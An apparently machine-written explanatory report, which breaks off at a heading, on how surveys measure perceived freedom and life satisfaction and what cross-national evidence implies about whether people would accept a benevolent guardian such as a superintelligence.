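# Perceived freedom, personal control and life satisfaction across societies: would people mind being governed by a guardian?

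## The question, the terms and the survey questions

Perceived freedom is how free people say they are to choose how they live, whatever the law allows. In surveys around the world, people who report more of it tend to report more satisfaction with their lives, and so do people who believe that what they do affects how their lives turn out. These findings are relevant to an old dispute about guardianship, an arrangement in which another party provides for people and has the final say over their lives, for their own good. Parents have this role with small children, and kings, colonial governors and asylum directors have claimed it over adults.

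One side in the dispute holds that people need to run their own lives, and would be unhappy even under a guardian who fed them, housed them, cured their illnesses and made every decision wisely. The other side expects people to get used to it. On this view, powerlessness makes people miserable mainly because it usually comes with poverty, fear and bad decisions by whoever is in charge, and a guardian who prevented those would leave them little to be miserable about. The surveys alone do not settle the dispute. The link between feeling free and being satisfied with life may reflect a need for freedom, but it may also arise because money, health and a cheerful temperament make people feel both free and satisfied.

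Research on artificial intelligence suggests a new candidate for the guardian: a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build one safely, govern it well and use the wealth it brings, until human labour is obsolete and nobody's effort serves a practical purpose. People still govern the AI in his scenario, but the reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of it imagines that a benevolent superintelligence might run the world, while people change their material surroundings as easily as a desktop background. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), instead describes an economy and institutions that gradually stop depending on people, without a benevolent ruler. In the milder of its scenarios, people stay prosperous but lose their influence. The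 paper considers this an enormous loss even if the quality of life never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. A footnote concedes that the idea of individual freedom as a central source of human flourishing is modern and Western, and that many earlier cultures would have found it wrong or incomprehensible.

### Two ways of minding

Whether people would mind being governed by a guardian is two questions. One is whether they would be less satisfied with their lives. The other is whether they would object, that is, say no when asked, refuse to go along, or want to take back the decision.

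A widow's son might take over her bank account because she has started to miss bills, and manage it well. A year later she might still rate her life at 8 out of 10, as she did before, but say at once, if asked, that she would like the account back. She would then object to the arrangement without being any less satisfied with her life. Her neighbour might hand over his own account with relief, find his weeks emptier than he expected, and drop from 8 to 6 without ever wanting to manage it again.

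The difference matters because the two sides often argue past each other over it. Adaptation is the return of life satisfaction towards its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. If the widow's rating had dipped to 6 and then climbed back to 8, she would have adapted, but her son still would not know whether she wanted her account. People can also object to guardianship without predicting that it will make anyone unhappy. Kulveit and colleagues object to a future in which living standards hold up. Philosophers in the republican tradition go further and hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if the power holder is kind and never uses it. Life satisfaction ratings could not refute this view, because it is not a claim about satisfaction.

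Evidence about whether people would object to being governed by a guardian has to come from other sources, mainly from what people do when they can keep or give up a decision right. A decision right is the authority to make a given choice, as distinct from the outcome of that choice. Experimenters have measured how much people will pay, or how much worse a result they will accept, to keep deciding for themselves.

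Timing complicates both questions. People who have never lived under a guardian can only guess how they would feel, and people who have lived under one for decades may have opinions that the guardian partly shaped. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. A superintelligence would presumably have a good deal of influence over culture. If a population raised no objection after fifty years of care, it would be hard to tell from a survey whether people had learned that the arrangement was good or had lost the habit of imagining another.

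### Freedom, control and autonomy

Writers on this subject use several terms that sound interchangeable but have different meanings. Perceived control is the belief that your actions affect how your life turns out. In 1966, the American psychologist Julian Rotter introduced a way to measure an influential version of this idea, called locus of control. People with an internal locus expect what happens to them to depend on their own behaviour, while people with an external locus attribute it to luck, fate or powerful others.

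Freedom and control often go together, but a person can have one without much of the other. A farmer with no landlord and no debts may plant whatever he likes, but he has little control if his harvest depends on the rain. A clerk in a strict bureaucracy may have almost no say over her daily work, yet have a fair amount of control over where she ends up because she knows exactly which examinations lead to which promotions. Freedom and control could also separate under a guardian, which would be about as powerful an "other" as anyone could meet. Someone who correctly believed that the important things in life depended on the guardian's decisions would score as external on Rotter's scale. But if the guardian reliably granted reasonable requests, that person might feel more in control than the farmer does.

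This report uses the concept of autonomy from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They claim that all people share three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective at what one does) and relatedness (feeling close to others). Waterschoot and Ryan (2026), in *The Impact of Democracy on People’s Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy*, define autonomy as the feeling of volition and self-endorsement in one's actions. A person acts autonomously when the action fits their values and they stand behind it, and loses autonomy when they feel pressured, controlled or silenced.

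Autonomy in this sense differs from independence and from having many options. A nun who has sincerely taken a vow of obedience can be highly autonomous while deciding very little. A teenager whose parents make him fend for himself against his wishes is independent without being autonomous. So even the theory that makes the strongest case for a need to run one's own life allows that people could be autonomous under a guardian, provided that they endorse the arrangement and do not merely put up with it. Waterschoot and Ryan allow that a citizen who identifies with the aims of a less democratic regime may not experience it as oppressive, a possibility that bears on the cross-national studies in the same paper.

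Two further terms, political freedom and individualism, describe societies more than individuals. Political freedom means the rights and liberties that people have in law and practice, as outside assessors rate them. The research organisation Freedom House produces the best-known ratings. The polling company Gallup, in *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026), contrasts those ratings with its own question, which is about personal, day-to-day freedom. Individualism is how far a culture puts personal goals and choices before those of the family or group.

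### How the surveys ask

Three survey programmes supply most of the international data. The World Values Survey, an academic project, interviews national samples in waves several years apart; its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2021. Gallup's World Poll typically collects about 1,000 answers per country each year. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the annual *World Happiness Report*, explains how the poll's questions work. The European Social Survey covers only Europe. Its question on freedom appears in the *ESS6 source main questionnaire* (European Social Survey, 2023), the English text for the sixth round, and the current form of its life satisfaction question is in the twelfth-round questionnaire (European Social Survey, 2026).

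| Survey | What people rate | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | How much "freedom of choice and control" they feel they have over how life turns out | 1 ("no choice at all") to 10 ("a great deal of choice") |
| Gallup | Their "freedom to choose what you do with your life" | Satisfied or dissatisfied |
| European Social Survey | "I feel I am free to decide for myself how to live my life" | Five steps, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" |
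| World Values Survey | Satisfaction with life as a whole these days | 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied) |
| European Social Survey | Satisfaction with life as a whole nowadays | 0 (extremely dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely satisfied) |
| Gallup | Their current life, as a position on a ladder | 0 (worst possible life for them) to 10 (best possible) |

Researchers use the World Values Survey question on freedom more than any other, but it is muddled. Interviewers first say that some people feel they have completely free choice and control, while others feel that what they do "has no real effect on what happens to them". The first description mixes freedom with control. The second is almost word for word Rotter's external locus of control, and it doesn't mention being unfree. Respondents then answer on a scale whose two labels mention only choice. A farmer who plants what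 he likes and waits for rain could honestly answer 9 or 3, and so could a person whose guardian granted most requests but kept the final say. Researchers can't tell from the answer whether the respondent was rating freedom or control.

The labels may also have changed over time. The economist Paolo Verme used the survey's data from 1981 to 2004, and the World Database of Happiness' *Study Verme (2008)* gives the scale as running from "none at all" to "a great deal", with no mention of choice. EMERGE, a collection of measures at the University of California San Diego, has the "choice" labels for the 2010–2012 wave. Either the questionnaire changed or somebody abbreviated the wording. The effect on answers is probably small, but a comparison over several decades would have to allow for it.

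Question order is another concern, because in the seventh wave the life satisfaction question comes directly after the one on freedom and control, and both use a 1 to 10 scale. Someone who has just answered 8 on freedom may lean towards 8 again, or may still have freedom in mind when judging their life. Either would make the two answers agree more closely than the underlying feelings do. In the European Social Survey, the freedom question is in a separate module on wellbeing, far from the life satisfaction question.

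Gallup's question avoids mixing freedom with control, but it measures people's satisfaction with their freedom rather than how much freedom they have. Satisfaction depends on what people want as well as what they have, so someone with few choices can answer "satisfied" and someone with many can answer "dissatisfied". This is a serious defect for the question of guardianship, because people who had got used to having decisions made for them might well say they were satisfied with their freedom, and an analyst would then count their adaptation as freedom.

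The yes-or-no format also loses detail. In the median country in 2025, 82% of adults said they were satisfied, and the data don't distinguish those who were barely content from those who felt entirely free. This matters less when researchers compare countries by the share who say yes, as Helliwell and colleagues do. They caution that because the same respondents report both their freedom and how their life is going, a common factor such as personality might affect both answers. They expect less of this in national averages, where individual differences tend to cancel out.

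The statement in the European Social Survey comes closest to measuring perceived freedom alone. It concerns deciding for oneself, not whether the decisions work out or how satisfied the person is with the amount of choice. As with other agree-or-disagree statements, some people agree with it because they agree with most things an interviewer reads to them. Its five-point scale is also coarse.

Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole. The questions about it are nearly identical across surveys, but the scales differ slightly. A 7 is seven-tenths of the way up a scale from 0 to 10 and two-thirds of the way up one from 1 to 10. Translation adds other small differences. In the Swiss questionnaire for the twelfth round of the European Social Survey, the ends of the scale mean "extremely" dissatisfied and satisfied in German and Italian, but the French version uses *très*,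 which means only "very". Translators are instructed to keep the wording of earlier rounds, which protects comparisons over time but leaves people in the same country with slightly different scales.

In Gallup's ladder question, devised by the psychologist Hadley Cantril, respondents picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst possible at the bottom, and say where they stand now. Researchers call the answer a life evaluation, a term best kept for this question. For comparing countries, Helliwell and colleagues prefer the ladder to questions about yesterday's emotions, because the answers are more stable and reflect the circumstances of life as a whole.

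The words "for them" let each person set the ends of the ladder, and those ends can move. If people under a guardian slowly stopped imagining lives in which they ran their own affairs, the best life they could imagine would become more like the one they had, and they could stay on the seventh rung or even climb to the eighth. Defenders of guardianship would call that contentment and critics would call it a loss of imagination, but ladder scores can't be used to decide which side is right. Ordinary life satisfaction questions have the same weakness, though less visibly, since nobody tells respondents what "completely satisfied" should mean.

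### Whether the questions capture autonomy

International surveys have room for only one or two questions on the subject, and those questions may not measure anything like what Deci and Ryan mean by autonomy. Waterschoot and Ryan tested this in an online survey of 535 English-speaking Americans. Participants answered four questions from an established scale of autonomy satisfaction, such as whether they feel "a sense of choice and freedom" in the things they undertake. They also answered two questions adapted from the European Social Survey, one on being free to decide how to live and one on making time for the things they really want to do. The survey also included two similar questions from the European Quality of Life Survey and the single item on freedom of choice and control from the World Values Survey.

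The three sets with more than one question correlated closely with one another, at .71 to .79, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The World Values Survey question correlated with them less strongly, at .54 to .63. A factor analysis, which identifies the fewest underlying dimensions that could produce a pattern of answers, found one behind all the autonomy questions.

The correlations of .54 to .63 between the single item and the four-question scale mean that the two share between 29% and 40% of their variation, which is the correlation squared. Noise limits how high that share can be, especially with a single question, because a person who says 7 today might say 6 or 8 next week for no particular reason. The scale had a reliability of .82, meaning that roughly 82% of the variation in its scores was not noise. The single item's reliability is unknown, since a survey that asks a question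 only once cannot measure it. If it were .60, which is a guess, the correlation could not be expected to exceed the square root of .82 × .60, or about .70, even if the item and the scale measured exactly the same thing. Compared with that maximum, .54 to .63 is a respectable result. The item seems to pick up a good part of what psychologists call autonomy, at least among these Americans.

The result doesn't support much more than that. The participants averaged 54 years of age, about two-thirds were women, and nearly a fifth had household incomes below $20,000. All of them lived in one rich, individualistic country, so the result doesn't show how a villager in Vietnam or a pensioner in Greece understands the same words. Some of the agreement among the longer measures is also close to repetition, because the two European surveys include a nearly identical question about being free to decide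 how to live one's life.

The larger gap is that Waterschoot and Ryan included no scale of locus of control, so they could not find out whether the World Values Survey item is related to perceived control at least as closely as to autonomy. They did not test Gallup's question.

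## How strongly perceived freedom predicts life satisfaction

The World Values Survey question on freedom and control is muddled, but it is one of the best predictors of life satisfaction that researchers have found. Gallup's question about satisfaction with freedom also helps to predict where countries stand on the ladder. "Predict" here means only that if you know how free a stranger feels, you can guess their life satisfaction more accurately. The guess may be good even if freedom has no effect on satisfaction. Similarly, the number of walking frames in a street is a fair guide to how many of its residents will go to hospital this year, but removing the frames would not prevent those hospital visits.

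### Holding other things constant

Because money can make people feel both freer and more satisfied, a raw comparison between people who feel free and people who don't is partly a comparison between rich and poor. Researchers try to separate the two with a regression, which fits an equation like this one to everybody's answers at once:

*satisfaction = a + b × freedom + c × income + d × health + error*

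The fitting procedure finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that bring the guesses as close as possible to the real answers, and the error is the difference that remains. The number of interest, *b*, is the expected difference in satisfaction between two people who are one step apart on freedom but have the same income and health. If *b* were 0.3, someone who answered 8 on freedom would probably rate their life about 0.6 higher than an equally rich and healthy person who answered 6.

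Researchers can only hold constant what the survey measured, and surveys seldom measure temperament. They can also hold too much constant. If freedom lets people find better-paid work, some of its benefit comes through income, and an equation that includes income leaves that part out of *b*. *Does legal freedom satisfy?* describes earlier research by Welsch in which civil rights stopped being a significant predictor whenever he added income to the equation. This may mean that rights raise satisfaction by making people richer. Abdur Rahman and Veenhoven (2018), in *Freedom and Happiness in Nations*, call such controls a medicine that is typically "worse than the disease" for comparing countries, because wealth, freedom and education tend to rise together. So *b* can be too high or too low, and adding more controls doesn't always make it more accurate.

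The same equation can be used to compare countries, with national averages in place of individual answers, but *b* then has a different meaning. Suppose that in two countries the people who feel freer than their compatriots are also more satisfied, perhaps because they are the bosses. Average satisfaction could still be 7 in both countries, even if people in one of them feel much freer overall. Freedom would then predict satisfaction within each country but not across the two. Conversely, honest courts might make a whole population feel freer and more satisfied, even if the people in it who felt freest were no more satisfied than their neighbours.

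This matters for guardianship because a guardian would take decisions away from everybody at once. If people enjoy having more say than those around them, comparing individuals would exaggerate how much a whole society would lose, since nobody would lose say relative to anyone else. Comparing countries avoids this problem, but countries where people feel free also differ in many other ways, and there are fewer than 200 countries to compare.

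### Between persons

In *Happiness, freedom and control*, Verme (2009) combined all the rounds of the World Values Survey and its European sister survey that were then available. The 2008 version of the study covers 267,870 adults, according to the World Database of Happiness. Verme found that the survey item on freedom and control predicts life satisfaction better than any other known factor, including health, employment, income, marriage and religion, both across countries and within them. In the 2008 version, he also analysed 74 countries separately, and in every one, people who reported more freedom and control were significantly more satisfied with their lives.

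He controlled for each person's income rank, employment, age, gender, marriage and university education, as well as the country's income and employment rate and the year of the survey. He also controlled for several attitudes, such as trust in other people and the importance of family, work and religion. Controlling for these attitudes may have removed a little of the effect of temperament, because a cheerful person probably trusts people more readily.

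With all of this held constant, the coefficient for freedom and control was 0.36. It comes from an ordered logit, a kind of regression for ordered answers such as satisfaction ratings, where the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9. The ordered logit therefore works with the odds of answering above any given point. Each extra step on the freedom scale multiplies the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 1.43, which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of 0.36.

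If someone who answers 6 on freedom has an even chance of rating their life at 8 or more, an otherwise identical person who answers 7 has a 59% chance (odds of 1.43 to 1). The chance is about 81% for someone who answers 10 and about 19% for someone who answers 2. These figures assume that every step on the freedom scale multiplies the odds by the same amount, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Even so, the difference is very large for two people with the same income rank, job status and family situation.

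The comparison with health, marriage and income is less fair than it looks, though. Perceived freedom and life satisfaction are both people's judgments of their own lives on a ten-point scale, while marriage is a fact. Two judgments about the same life will usually correlate more strongly than a judgment and a fact. Such data also treat happy and miserable marriages the same. A better comparison might be with people's satisfaction with their household finances, which the World Values Survey also measures from 1 to 10. If perceived freedom predicted life satisfaction better than that too, the result would be more surprising than the one for income.

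Verme argues that the freedom item measures both freedom of choice and locus of control well, and is not a proxy for happiness, as a sceptic might claim. He thinks this combination helps explain why the item predicts life satisfaction so strongly. People with an internal locus of control, who believe they shape their own lives, can make use of an extra choice, while people who put everything down to fate gain little from one. He reports that people with an internal locus value freedom of choice more and are happier.

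The theory is plausible, and the correlations that Waterschoot and Ryan found between the item and a longer autonomy scale also suggest that the item measures more than cheerfulness. But it could measure freedom and control and still partly reflect cheerfulness. If a cheerful temperament correlated at .5 with each of two answers, the answers would correlate at .25 (.5 × .5) even if they had nothing else in common. Verme's result is good evidence that satisfied people nearly everywhere feel free and in control, but weaker evidence of how much less satisfied they would be if they lost that feeling.

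### Between countries

Helliwell and colleagues use Gallup's data to explain each country's average ladder score in each year. Their regression covers 2,365 country-years from 155 countries between 2005 and 2025 and includes six factors: income per person, healthy life expectancy, social support (having relatives or friends to count on in trouble), satisfaction with freedom, generosity and perceived corruption. Together, these factors account for about three-quarters of the variation in national scores.

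The coefficient for freedom is 1.546, with a standard error of 0.297. The freedom variable is the share of people who say they are satisfied with their freedom, from 0 to 1, so a difference of ten percentage points is associated with a difference of 0.15 points on the ladder. Given the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 0.10 to 0.21. The range is this wide because the researchers do not treat repeated observations from the same country, such as twenty years of Finnish data, as independent.

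Income enters the equation as a logarithm, so every doubling counts the same, whether from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. Its coefficient is 0.297, and the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so a doubling of income goes with a rise in life satisfaction of 0.297 × 0.693, or about 0.21 points. The share of the population satisfied with their freedom would have to be about 13 percentage points higher to predict the same rise.

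The table makes five of the factors roughly comparable. The last column comes from a second regression by Helliwell and colleagues, which also holds people's emotions constant. Generosity is missing because its coefficient was too small to distinguish from zero.

| Difference between two countries | Ladder points | Ladder points, emotions held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the income per person | 0.21 | 0.23 |
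| 10 percentage points more people with someone to count on | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 5 more years of healthy life expectancy | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 10 percentage points more people satisfied with their freedom | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 10 percentage points less perceived corruption | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Freedom is clearly the strongest predictor of life satisfaction in Verme's study, but not in comparisons between countries. A gap of ten percentage points in social support goes with almost twice as large a difference on the ladder as the same gap in freedom. Countries also differ in income by much more than a factor of two. A tenfold income gap goes with about 0.68 points on the ladder, as much as a gap of 44 percentage points in freedom. In the median country, 82% of adults are already satisfied with their freedom, so that share can rise by at most 18 percentage points.

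The share has more room to fall than to rise. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* for an earlier version of this regression give the average national share as 71%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A median country that fell from 82% to 41% would be two standard deviations below average, which is low but within the normal range of the data. The regression predicts that its ladder score would be 0.63 points lower. If the coefficients were causal, average income would have to rise more than eightfold to offset that drop.

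A guardian that met everyone's material needs might well manage that, and might add years of healthy life too. The calculation therefore seems to support those who expect people to be content under a guardian, but it rests on two assumptions. First, the equation adds its terms together, which assumes that enough income can make up for any loss of freedom. It would give an exchange rate between freedom and money even if people had a need for freedom that nothing else could replace. Second, the calculation assumes that people under a guardian would not get used to it and tell Gallup that they were satisfied with their freedom.

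In the earlier version, which used 776 country-years from 2005 to 2012, the coefficient was 1.2. That is within the margin of error of the present figure, so the size of the coefficient is not an accident of one year's data. The two estimates are not independent, though, because the later data include the earlier data.

### The part that positive emotions explain

In the second regression, the coefficient for freedom falls by slightly more than half, from 1.546 to 0.734. No other significant factor in the table falls by nearly as large a share. Helliwell and colleagues measure positive emotions by whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves, and learned or did something interesting the day before. The negative emotions are worry, sadness and anger, and they add nothing to the prediction once the positive ones are in the equation.

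Where ten percentage points more people are satisfied with their freedom, the positive-emotion score, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.039 higher. One point of that score goes with 2.157 points on the ladder, so 0.039 goes with 0.08. The estimate for freedom therefore falls by about half, from 0.15 in the first regression to 0.07 in the last column of the table.

Helliwell and colleagues take this to mean that much of freedom's influence passes through positive emotions. People who can choose what to do spend more of their time on things they enjoy or find interesting, and this seems to make their lives better. If so, 1.546 is the better estimate of how much freedom matters, because enjoyment is one of the ways freedom benefits people.

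The regression fits equally well with the explanation that cheerfulness comes first. A cheerful population might rate both its freedom and its life more generously, in which case holding emotions constant would remove a distortion and 0.734 would be the better estimate. Under either explanation, a clear association remains, since 0.734 is more than two and a half times its standard error.

If freedom matters largely because it leads to enjoyable and interesting days, as the first explanation suggests, a guardian who arranged such days could provide much of the benefit without the freedom. The remaining half of the benefit would be harder to replace, and researchers don't know what it consists of.

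### Whether a country can have too much freedom

A straight-line equation assumes that each step up in freedom adds the same amount of satisfaction. But the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm thought that freedom could leave people isolated and anxious, and the psychologist Barry Schwartz argued that too many options make people less happy, which he called the paradox of choice. If they are right about whole societies, satisfaction should stop rising or begin to fall in the freest countries.

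Abdur Rahman and Veenhoven looked for such a turning point in 101 findings from the World Database of Happiness, an archive that describes each result in a standard format. Every finding compares average life satisfaction, or a close equivalent, between countries with more and less freedom. Most of the associations were positive, and the positive ones were much more likely to be statistically significant. The association was most consistent for economic freedom, such as the freedom to trade. In Gehring's study of 79 countries, the association with economic freedom was nearly the same for men and women, old and young, high and low social classes, and the political left and right.

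The synthesis found no sign that any country had too much freedom. Almost every kind of freedom tested was still significantly associated with higher satisfaction among the freest countries, while the results among the least free countries were mixed. Abdur Rahman and Veenhoven suggest that people in free countries have become better at choosing as their choices multiplied, because they are better educated and live in more individualistic cultures.

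This is reassuring about elections, markets and travel, but it is little evidence about perceived freedom. Most of the 101 findings concern laws, institutions, education or culture. Only a handful concern how free people feel or how satisfied they are with their freedom, and none of those are among the separate results for the freest countries. The evidence against a turning point for perceived freedom is a scatterplot in which countries where people feel freer also tend to score higher on the ladder, with no visible bend at the top. Counting positive and negative results also doesn't measure how large the effects are, and some of the cells behind the conclusion contain only one or two findings.

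National averages could also hide people who find choice a burden. If one person in ten would rather have somebody else decide, more freedom could still make a country better off on average while making those people worse off. Schwartz's claim is mainly about such people. They are the most likely to welcome a guardian, but averages can't show how many of them there are.

The evidence is also less consistent for legal freedom than for perceived freedom. *Does legal freedom satisfy?* lists earlier studies that found civil rights to be good for satisfaction, others that found this only in rich countries, and several that found no significant link. By contrast, both Verme and Helliwell and colleagues found a clear link between satisfaction and what people say about their own freedom. Either perceived freedom matters more than legal freedom, or part of the stronger link comes from asking the same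 people about both their freedom and their satisfaction.

### Cheerful people

Cheerful people may rate their freedom, their friends and their lives more highly than gloomy people in the same circumstances. Abdur Rahman and Veenhoven raise the related possibility that being happy gives people a rosier view of how free they are.

Helliwell and colleagues tested how far this affects their comparison of countries. They split each country's respondents at random into two halves and used the first half's answers about freedom, social support, generosity and corruption to predict the second half's average position on the ladder. A cheerful Dane in the first half could still raise Denmark's freedom score but not its ladder score, which came from other Danes.

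The coefficients for all four factors fell by less than 6%. The link should have weakened much more if cheerful individuals had produced it. A 6% drop would reduce the coefficient of 1.546 to about 1.45. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller samples, since noisier averages weaken predictions. The small size of the drop supports the researchers' expectation that personality differences mostly cancel out in national averages.

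The test can't support Verme's result in the same way. Researchers can calculate a national average from one group of Danes as well as from another, but a link between persons depends on whether the people who feel free are also the ones who are satisfied. If researchers paired one Dane's freedom rating with a randomly chosen other Dane's life satisfaction, they would find no link, however much freedom mattered to each of them. Both answers have to come from the same person, so that person's temperament can affect both.

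### Neighbouring questions

The carry-over of answers from one question to the next may also have strengthened the link in Verme's data. He used the fourth wave of the World Values Survey, which had the two questions side by side, as in the seventh wave but in the opposite order. Interviewers in Sweden in 1999 asked about life satisfaction in question 81, according to IHSN's *How satisfied are you with your life (V81)* (2021), a page in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue. They asked about freedom in question 82 and showed respondents an answer card they had already used, according to IHSN's *How much freedom you feel (V82)* (2021). The scale then ran from "none at all" to "a great deal", so the labels did change later.

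Comparing the sixth wave with others could show how much the carry-over matters. In the sixth wave, life satisfaction was question 23, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS 2010-2012 Wave, revised master* (2012), and freedom was question 55, according to IHSN's *How much freedom of choice and control over own life (V55)* (2021). After some thirty questions on other subjects, few people would remember which number they had picked. If asking the two questions close together inflates the link, the link should be weaker in the sixth wave than in the fourth or seventh for the same countries. Until somebody makes that comparison, we can reasonably treat Verme's coefficient of 0.36 as somewhat too high. Gallup's version is less open to the problem, because people can't carry a number over from a ladder to a question that allows only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied".

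### Cultural styles of answering

Splitting the sample removes individual quirks in answering but not national habits, because people in both halves of a country's sample share them. If Danes were brought up not to complain, for example, both halves of the Danish sample would say they were satisfied with their freedom and put themselves high on the ladder, so the link would remain after the split. The figure of less than 6% therefore does not measure cultural differences in answering.

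Such differences probably exist. Latin American countries score about half a point higher on the ladder than the six factors predict, and Southeast Asian countries about 0.3 points lower. Helliwell and colleagues attribute the Latin American gap partly to close family and social life, which would mean that people's lives there really are going better than predicted. They suggest that in East Asia, where scores are only slightly below the predictions, how people think about and report on their lives may play a part. Allowing for these regional gaps hardly changes the relative importance of the six factors.

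Abdur Rahman and Veenhoven cite an estimate by Veenhoven that cultural bias in measurement accounts for only about 5% of the differences in average happiness between countries. If that means 5% of the variance, the typical bias is about 22% of a standard deviation (the square root of .05). National ladder scores have a standard deviation of a little over one point, so the bias would typically be about a quarter of a point, which is close to the 0.23 points that go with a difference of one standard deviation in freedom. This bias could therefore account for a good part of the link if people in the countries that overstated their happiness also overstated their freedom, but it would hardly matter if the two biases were unrelated.

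Another regression by Helliwell and colleagues provides better evidence. It gives every country its own starting level, so a habit of answering that stays the same from year to year does not affect the coefficients. The results were similar, differing mainly in that the coefficients for income and generosity were larger and the one for healthy life expectancy was insignificant. A fixed national habit of giving positive answers is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the link with freedom.

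A temporary national mood is harder to rule out. After a good year, people may feel both freer and more satisfied with their lives, even if they have no more choice than before. Controlling for laughter and enjoyment on the previous day should remove much of this effect, and the coefficient for freedom is still 0.734 in the regression that does so.

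## What happens to satisfaction when freedom rises or falls

Comparing Moldova with itself twenty years earlier is a better test of whether freedom affects satisfaction than comparing it with Denmark. Moldova's climate, its religious history and the way its people answer surveys have probably changed little in that time, so they can't explain much of a change in satisfaction. If satisfaction rises where people come to feel freer and falls where they come to feel less free, freedom is more likely to be a cause.

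Suppose that a country's average satisfaction in a given year is

*satisfaction = national constant + b × freedom + everything else*

The constant stands for whatever is peculiar to the country and stays the same. Subtracting the first survey from the last removes it:

*change in satisfaction = b × change in freedom + change in everything else*

The last term remains a problem because an economic boom or the end of a war can make people feel both freer and more satisfied within the same decade. The equation also doesn't show whether freedom raises satisfaction or the reverse, since people whose lives improve for some other reason may start to feel freer. To address these problems, researchers have followed the same individuals from year to year and studied restrictions that governments imposed suddenly.

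### Fifty-two countries from 1981 to 2007

Inglehart, Foa and colleagues (2008) found in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* that happiness rose in 45 of 52 countries, using national surveys from 1981 to 2007. They were testing the view, once held by many researchers, that happiness fluctuates around a set point, so a society cannot become lastingly happier. An index that combines happiness with life satisfaction rose in only 40 countries, so in at least five, people called themselves happier while their life satisfaction fell by enough to cancel the gain.

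They then compared these changes with changes in felt free choice, using the World Values Survey question on freedom and control. Changes in free choice explained 30% of the variation in the index changes. This corresponds to a correlation of about .55, which is high for such noisy data, since each change is the difference between two survey averages that both have a margin of error. Because the equation contained no other factors, the 30% also includes the influence of anything that tended to rise along with free choice.

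In another of their models, free choice was not statistically significant. Its coefficient was 0.149 with a standard error of 0.210, so the plausible range runs from about −0.26 to 0.56, which includes both no effect and a sizeable one. Inglehart and colleagues think economic growth, democratization and social tolerance make people feel freer, and feeling freer makes them happier. If they are right, all of these tend to rise together, and a regression on 52 countries that includes several of them can hardly separate their effects, which could explain the imprecise estimate. However, the data would look much the same if growth made people happier directly and also made them feel freer because they had more money.

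The paper also uses a multilevel model, which analyses differences between individuals and between countries at the same time. Adding free choice raised the share of variation the model explained from 6% to 15% among individuals and from 50% to 71% among countries. The increase among countries is large, since free choice accounts for more than two-fifths of the variation previously left unexplained. But each wave of the survey includes new people, so the individual result compares people with one another and not with their earlier selves, and temperament can affect this result as it can affect Verme's.

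Each supposed source of felt freedom is plausible. Money lets people do things they could not afford before, democratization removes legal barriers, and tolerance allows women, gay people and religious minorities to live in ways their neighbours once punished. A guardian might provide money and tolerance while abolishing democracy. Whether people would still feel free would depend on how much each source contributes, which is hard to work out from a period when all three were generally increasing.

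Another problem is that several formerly communist countries joined the World Values Survey only in the 1990s, when their economies were in a deep slump. Suppose that satisfaction in one of them fell from 6 to 4 before the first survey and then climbed to 5.5. The data would show a gain of 1.5 points, although people were still half a point less satisfied than under communism. Felt freedom may have recovered over the same years because people could afford more. The country would then count as evidence that freedom raises wellbeing, when both might have risen only because the economy recovered.

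### Guaranteed provision without political freedom

The end of communism is also a test of what happens when a population loses a provider and gains political freedom. Eastern Europe's communist governments guaranteed employment, education and health care. Rents were low, and state enterprises often ran nurseries and clinics for their workers. The ruling party decided who governed, what the newspapers printed and who could travel abroad. When the system collapsed between 1989 and 1991, people in much of the region gained competitive elections, passports and a freer press. Within a few years, many had lost their jobs and the services their employers had provided.

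*Lost in transition* (Easterlin, 2009) reports that life satisfaction fell and then rose with economic output, but recovered less. By 2005, GDP averaged about 25% above its early 1990s level, while life satisfaction had typically only returned to its level of those years and was arguably still lower than before the transition. People had become more satisfied with their material living standards but less satisfied with their work, health and family lives.

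The comparison with life under communism is the weakest part of this evidence. Surveys from before the transition are scarce, and people in a police state had reason to be careful about what they told an interviewer. If they overstated their satisfaction, the later fall would look larger than it was.

The slow recovery is less surprising given how weakly income is tied to life satisfaction. In the regression by Helliwell and colleagues, a 25% rise in income goes with only 0.07 points on Gallup's ladder, and halving a country's income would lower its score by only 0.21. By that estimate, lost output alone would have reduced satisfaction only slightly. The fall in satisfaction with work, health and family life suggests that people suffered more from losing security and routine than from losing income.

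In an earlier version of the study, Easterlin reported that less educated people and those over 30 suffered most, while men and women were affected about equally. He suggested that satisfaction responded so strongly to the fall in GDP because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. According to *Capitalism vs. Socialism*, a Live Science news article about the research, the findings suggest that personal economic stability may matter more to life satisfaction than GDP or the political system.

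Those who expect people to be content under a guardian can cite this history. Satisfaction fell while liberties grew, and the new freedoms did not make up for the lost guarantees. If people needed freedom above all, the early 1990s should have been among the best years Eastern Europeans could remember.

Their opponents can reply that people gained the vote at the same time as they lost jobs and clinics. The fall in satisfaction shows that those losses can outweigh the gain, but it doesn't show that the vote was worth nothing, because satisfaction might have fallen further without it. Hundreds of thousands of East Germans also marched in 1989 against the government that provided for them, so they objected to it, however satisfied they would have told a pollster they were.

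Loss aversion also makes it risky to use Eastern Europe to predict what would happen if people lost freedom. Eastern Europeans gained freedom but lost security, and the loss of security hurt more than its size would suggest. People who passed from self-government to a guardian would gain security but lose decision rights, so loss aversion would magnify the loss of control instead.

### The trend to 2025

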